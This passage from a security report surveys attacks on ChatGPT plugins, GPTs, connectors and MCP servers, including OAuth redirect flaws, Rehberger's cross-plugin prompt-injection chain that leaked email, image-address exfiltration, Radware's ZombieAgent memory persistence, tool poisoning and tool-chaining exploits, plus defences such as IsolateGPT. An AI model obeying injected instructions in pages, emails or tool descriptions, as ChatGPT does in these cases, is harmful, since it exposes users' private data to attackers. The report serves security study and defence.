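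By November 2024, nine of the 16 vulnerable platforms had introduced fixes, two were working on them, and five had not responded. Six of the nine had started comparing app identifiers. The other three had added a consent screen, which relies on users to recognise and refuse a malicious app.

A follow-up study, *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found related flaws in services for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with outside tools. It examined companies that manage OAuth connections for other developers. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore used one redirect URI for all its customers and all the services they connected, so a malicious customer could add a false connector and receive Dropbox codes belonging to another customer's users. The attacker needed only a developer account and no longer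 relied on an open marketplace. Amazon responded by giving each connector its own redirect URI and checking that it matched.

The same study found 40 vendors vulnerable to an attack that is the reverse of the one Salt first found. The attacker starts linking an account and sends the unfinished link to a victim. When the victim completes the exchange, the service gives the attacker access to the victim's account. The attack works when the service identifies the user from the link and does not check who is logged in at the end. Both the user and the app therefore have to be the same at the start and end of the exchange.

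### What current rules require

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's general guidance and was published in January 2025. MCP, the standard behind ChatGPT's current apps, has its own authorization rules, which build on OAuth. The latest version dates from 28 July 2026.

| Check | RFC 9700 | MCP, July 2026 |
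|---|---|---|
| The redirect URI exactly matches a registered one | Required, except for port numbers in some native apps | Required |
| The session that started the exchange finishes it | Required, through a state parameter, PKCE or an equivalent | PKCE required, state parameter recommended |
| The code came from the expected authorization server | Required when a client deals with several servers | The client must check the server's identifier if it receives one |

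Exact matching would have prevented both the Kesem AI flaw and the domain-only version. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that looser matching proved error-prone and led to several successful attacks.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is a newer protection for authorization codes. The client (the program asking for access) creates a random secret, sends a hash of it at the start of the exchange, and must later produce the secret to redeem the code. The hash is useful because the attacker doesn't know the secret, unlike the email addresses hashed at PluginLab. RFC 9700 lets a client rely on PKCE instead of the state parameter once it has confirmed that the server supports PKCE. But the server that issued the code also checks the secret, so this works only if that server can be trusted. In Salt's attack on ChatGPT, the server belonged to the attacker's own plugin and could have accepted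 any secret. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires PKCE but only recommends the state parameter.

PKCE does not stop the cross-app attacks either. A malicious app that forwards the victim to Dropbox can replace the hash with one from the attacker's session, so the stolen code works in that session.

MCP guards against this confusion by checking the issuer, the identifier of the authorization server that supplied the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to record the expected issuer at the start and compare it with the one that comes back. But it only advises authorization servers to send the identifier. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it does, the client may proceed, so a user's safety can depend on whether the honest service has adopted the feature. A later version of the specification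 is expected to make sending the identifier mandatory.

Luo and colleagues doubt that issuer checks suit platforms with many apps. An official Dropbox app and another developer's Dropbox app can share an authorization server, and therefore an issuer. RFC 9700 permits separate redirect URIs instead, but only when issuer checks are unavailable. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger rules. Platforms would generally have to compare identifiers for each set of tools and ensure that the same user starts and finishes authorization. The document is still a draft, and two of the cross-app researchers co-wrote it.

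MCP also has a rule for proxy servers, which connect AI applications to an outside service. If a proxy uses the same identity with that service for every application, the service may rely on a user's earlier consent and issue a code without asking again, even when an attacker's application started the request. The proxy must therefore obtain the user's consent separately for each application that registers with it.

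These rules don't protect every server, because authorization is optional in MCP and even developers who include it can omit a check. On 4 November 2025, *Missing validation of redirect_uri on OAuth callback handler* (whoiskatrin, 2025) disclosed a flaw in Cloudflare's MCP demonstration applications. The applications carried the redirect URI inside the state parameter, but when the browser returned, they did not check that it matched the address in the original request. The advisory rated the flaw moderate and directed users to a corrected version. Anyone who had built a server from the earlier demonstration code would have had to correct their own copy.

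## Which weaknesses remained in GPTs and agent tools?

A secure OAuth exchange connects a plugin to the right account, but it doesn't control what triggers the plugin's later requests. In May 2023, Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could trigger them, using an account the user had correctly and intentionally linked.

His attack involved two plugins. WebPilot read web pages, and Zapier could reach a user's email, files and Slack messages. Rehberger explained the sequence in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his security blog:

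1. The attacker placed instructions for the model in the text of a web page.
2. A user with both plugins enabled asked ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot returned its text.
3. ChatGPT followed the instructions as if they were the user's. It called Zapier, which returned the user's latest email.
4. ChatGPT summarised the email in 20 words and added the summary to a web address that belonged to the attacker.
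5. ChatGPT asked WebPilot to open that address, and the request carried the summary to the attacker's server.

The user did nothing after asking for the page, and the attacker didn't have to own it, since a comment on somebody else's website would also reach the model. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that instructions hidden in PDFs could also trigger other plugins.

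Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery. He had first noticed it when a web page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through Expedia, which wasted only a little of the user's time. The problem became serious with Zapier, which could act in the user's private accounts with the user's authority.

Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program (the deputy) to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. Here the deputy was ChatGPT, which sent Zapier a properly authorised request. Zapier had no way to detect that the request had originated in a web page.

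The best-known example on the ordinary web is cross-site request forgery, where a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site or to the visitor's home router. That attack mainly threatens to change things, because browsers normally stop the hostile site from reading the reply. ChatGPT had no such barrier. The email entered the same context as the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT had several ways of sending it out. Reading was therefore as dangerous as writing, as Rehberger stressed in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. OpenAI's mid-2023 rule required confirmation for requests that might alter a user's data, so it did not cover the theft of an email.

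### Who should ask for confirmation?

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Without the login, an attacker could have used injected text to tell ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. A developer named Saif complained in the OpenAI forum thread *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?* that visiting Zapier's website to approve each request made the plugin worse to use.

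OpenAI announced that it would reject plugins that broke its confirmation rule. To check whether it did, Rehberger collected the metadata of 445 approved plugins and picked out the 51 that used OAuth. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that he tried a few of these and found more that were vulnerable. One was Chat with Code, which a hostile web page could use to make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. By then, Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times, with little response. He also wrote to plugin developers, some of whom never answered.

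A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (a public note about a problem) on GitHub without being asked, apparently by accident. A few hours after the report reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers, OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin because the plugin did not ask for confirmation. Other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store. Rehberger wanted ChatGPT itself to ask for confirmation, so that users' safety would not depend on hundreds of developers.

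### The image that carried a conversation

Conversations could also leak through images, even without a plugin that had access to an account. ChatGPT could display an image from any web address, and the user's browser requested that address as soon as the image appeared in a reply. Injected instructions could make ChatGPT add part of the conversation to the address of an image on the attacker's server, so the browser's request would send that text to the attacker.

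Roman Samoilenko found this flaw at the end of March 2023. Rehberger found it independently and reported it on 9 April. OpenAI marked his report "won't fix" and told him that displaying images this way was a feature it did not plan to change.

Rehberger then found a way to take much more data, which he described in Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. A long conversation is hard to fit in an image's web address, so his injected text had ChatGPT pass the conversation to a plugin that made documents, diagrams or videos. The plugin stored the result online and returned a link, and the image's address only had to include that link. In one test, the HeyGen plugin produced a video with the conversation in its subtitles. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft in September 2023 and received only an automated reply.

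OpenAI changed its position in December 2023, eight months after the first report. The web version of ChatGPT began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Rehberger tested this check in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The check blocked his original attack but still let through some images from his own server. When he gave each letter and digit its own image address, nine of the 36 passed, which was enough to spell out the word "hi". The iPhone app did not yet have the check. The security company Tenable (2025) later found a way to bypass the check, and OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published its advisory.

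### What GPTs fixed

Paganini, writing for the website Security Affairs, quoted Salt Security's conclusion that GPTs were "effectively addressing the majority of concerns" it had raised about plugins. Salt also said it had found vulnerabilities in GPTs, and OODA Loop reported that Salt would describe them in a later post. Salt does not appear to have published that post, so its remaining concerns are unknown.

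The maker of a GPT could mark an Action as consequential, which made ChatGPT ask the user for confirmation before calling it. Rehberger welcomed this improvement in Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, although he thought the dialog gave users too little information about what the Action would do. The maker also decided whether to use the setting. OpenAI's built-in tools had a similar weakness. In Rehberger's tests, a web page could make ChatGPT add or delete entries in its memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user between chats, and the attack worked nearly every time.

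Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, examined GPTs more broadly. They considered three situations: a malicious GPT with an innocent user, an innocent GPT with a malicious user, and both malicious. They listed the channels through which data could pass, such as conversation, files and linked accounts, and worked through STRIDE, a standard checklist of six types of security threat. They identified 26 potential attack vectors and partly or fully validated 19, leaving others untested to avoid disrupting OpenAI's service.

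In one example, a GPT claimed to search GitHub for code but fetched a page there that the attacker had chosen. ChatGPT showed the user only the trusted domain, "github.com". In another, a GPT that checked the grammar of a tax form quietly copied the user's personal details into a file. ChatGPT told users that the makers of GPTs could not view their chats, but the researchers concluded that a malicious GPT could easily steal data from a chat.

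The total of 26 somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers described 15 kinds of attack and counted some more than once when different parties could carry them out. Their examples also include users obtaining a GPT's private instructions, which harms the GPT's maker, not the public. The GitHub example matters more for the comparison with plugins, because OpenAI controlled the on-screen message and could have shown the full address.

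In 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a flaw in Actions that endangered OpenAI itself. The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to contact a system the outsider cannot reach. According to *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025), the maker of a GPT could enter almost any address for an Action and press a test button, and OpenAI's servers would send the request. Krut directed a request to an internal service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that issues credentials to programs running there.

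OpenAI accepted only encrypted HTTPS addresses, but the Azure service used unencrypted HTTP. Krut got around this by entering an HTTPS address that redirected to the service. The service also required a particular header (a labelled line in the request), which he supplied through the field for an API key. The service then returned a token for Azure's management interface. This made OpenAI's server a confused deputy, though no language model was involved.

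OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. Developers know how to validate an address, but nobody had a reliable way to stop a model from following injected text. OpenAI's different response to the image leak therefore may not show that it cared more about its own servers than about its users.

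### ZombieAgent

By 2025 ChatGPT had connectors, which linked it to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. One user could now have the combination that Rehberger had exploited, private data and text from strangers, in a single inbox. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the security company's researcher Zvika Babo described four attacks:

| Attack | How the instructions arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|
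| Zero-click theft | An email that ChatGPT read during a Gmail task | ChatGPT sent private data to the attacker |
| One-click theft | A file that the user shared with ChatGPT | The same |
| Persistence | A shared file that changed ChatGPT's memory | The theft continued in later chats |
| Propagation | An email | ChatGPT sent addresses from the inbox to the attacker, whose server emailed the same attack to them |

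"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the attacker's email, though they still had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT then sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer could not block it.

OpenAI had already tried to prevent this kind of theft by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, with nothing added. Babo's email therefore supplied an address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. Rehberger had used much the same trick against the image check in 2023.

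The persistence attack got around another restriction. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use memory after a connector in the same chat, but it did let ChatGPT use a connector after memory. Babo's file stored a rule in memory for ChatGPT to begin each reply by reading a certain email and following its instructions. Memory held only the rule, and the addresses for sending data out stayed in the email.

Babo reported the attacks on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December. Radware did not explain how the fix worked, so it is hard to judge whether another variation would succeed. Radware has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection for AI agents, but BugCrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug-reporting programme, reproduced the attack before passing the report to OpenAI.

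A later flaw resembled the one that let attackers install plugins through a link. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity Labs had found a way to put instructions for ChatGPT's Agent Builder inside a link. An employee tricked by the link could launch an attacker-controlled agent in their own workspace. Zenity named the flaw AgentForger, and OpenAI fixed it.

### Descriptions and combinations in MCP

MCP tools come with written descriptions that can steer a model, just as AMZPRO's description steered ChatGPT. A deliberate attack of this kind is called tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first revealing how severe it could be in MCP.

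An attacker publishes an MCP server with instructions hidden in a tool's description, and these enter the model's context when the user connects the server. The model may never call the poisoned tool but still follow its instructions when using a different, trustworthy tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that attackers can also use invisible characters to hide text from human reviewers. However, according to *MCP-ITP*, ordinary injection text is much less successful in a tool's description than in its results, so an attacker needs wording designed for descriptions.

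*Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, audited 414 of them, and recorded tool poisoning on 47 (11%). That proportion may not hold for MCP as a whole, because the population changed so fast. Of the 464 servers found in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later. It is also unclear how many of the 47 were hostile, since a scanner could flag a merely self-promoting description, like Expedia's, as poisoning.

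*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, assumed that servers were honest and looked for flaws that an outsider could exploit. In one example, a server has two tools. The first runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and the second writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to save a forbidden command in a file, then ask the first tool to run that file. The first tool checks only the request it receives, which looks harmless. A conventional scanner would not detect the connection between the tools because neither calls the other in the code.

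The researchers built a program, SCAN-MCP, to find such combinations. A language model matched each tool to the code behind it and proposed ways data could travel from one tool to another. Conventional software then checked the proposals against the code and discarded those that did not match it. For each remaining proposal, the model sketched an attack and stated what effect it should have.

SCAN-MCP analysed the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 unconfirmed reports of security flaws, 31% of which involved a chain of tools. To estimate how many reports were correct, the researchers tested 150 of them, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and reproduced the stated effect in 124 (83%). Nineteen of the 20 chains in the sample worked. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of those 19, none of the attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that the attacks depended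 on the combination of tools.

The sample supports the claim that most reports describe real flaws, but it can't be used to estimate how many servers are vulnerable, since one server can produce many reports. A working attack is also not always serious. An attacker must be able to get requests to the tools, and a server that runs only on its owner's computer is harder to reach than a public one. Prompt injection can provide that access if the owner's model reads hostile text. Attackers don't need prompt injection to reach many public servers. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 41% had no authentication.

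### Keeping the apps apart

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner recommended isolation in their plugin study and later built it with colleagues. *SECGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version and illustrated it with two invented taxi apps. Metro Hail offered a ride for $51.80 and Quick Ride offered one for $57, but Quick Ride's description contained an instruction to add $10 to any Metro Hail fare. In an ordinary system with a shared context, the model followed the instruction and booked the more expensive ride. SecGPT booked Metro Hail because Quick Ride's instructions never reached the model that handled Metro Hail.

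The full design, renamed IsolateGPT, has a hub and a set of spokes. Each spoke runs one app with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. The hub receives the user's request, selects the apps needed and passes messages between them. The part that passes messages is conventional code without a language model, so injected text cannot change its behaviour. An app that needs help from another must send the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user for permission. The hub adds a warning if the app's request does not fit the plan it has already made from the user's words.

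Rehberger's attack would become harder at the third step. The web page could still take over the model in WebPilot's spoke, but that model would have no direct access to Zapier and would have to request the user's email through the hub. Because the user had only asked for a web page, the permission dialog would carry a warning.

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) ran 1,598 attacks against the design and against a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With it, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and all of these dialogs contained a warning. Those attacks would still fail if the user refused, so 7.6% is not a success rate. The researchers did not test whether users would refuse, and users who see many dialogs may stop reading them. Most of the attacks came from an existing collection, so they were not designed to defeat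 IsolateGPT.

Isolation made little difference to the quality of the answers, but it took longer:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of the requests. The delay was greatest when a request needed several apps, which is also when isolation is most useful. The test software granted every permission automatically, so the measured times exclude the time a person would spend reading the dialogs. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues expected better engineering and cheaper models to reduce both the delay and the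 cost.

IsolateGPT does not protect an app from hostile text that the app itself reads. If a malicious email takes over an email app, isolation keeps the attack away from the user's cloud drive but not from the inbox, which was all that Babo's zero-click attack needed. The remaining defence would be IsolateGPT's rule that the user must approve any irreversible action, such as sending an email, but opening a web address might not count as one.

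ChatGPT's current apps also rely partly on user consent. OpenAI's permission settings now make ChatGPT responsible for asking for it, as Rehberger urged in 2023, but they do not remove the danger of one app influencing another, which *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) examines. OpenAI has not published a specification for the apps platform, so the researchers had to work out its behavior from the compressed code that ChatGPT delivers to users.
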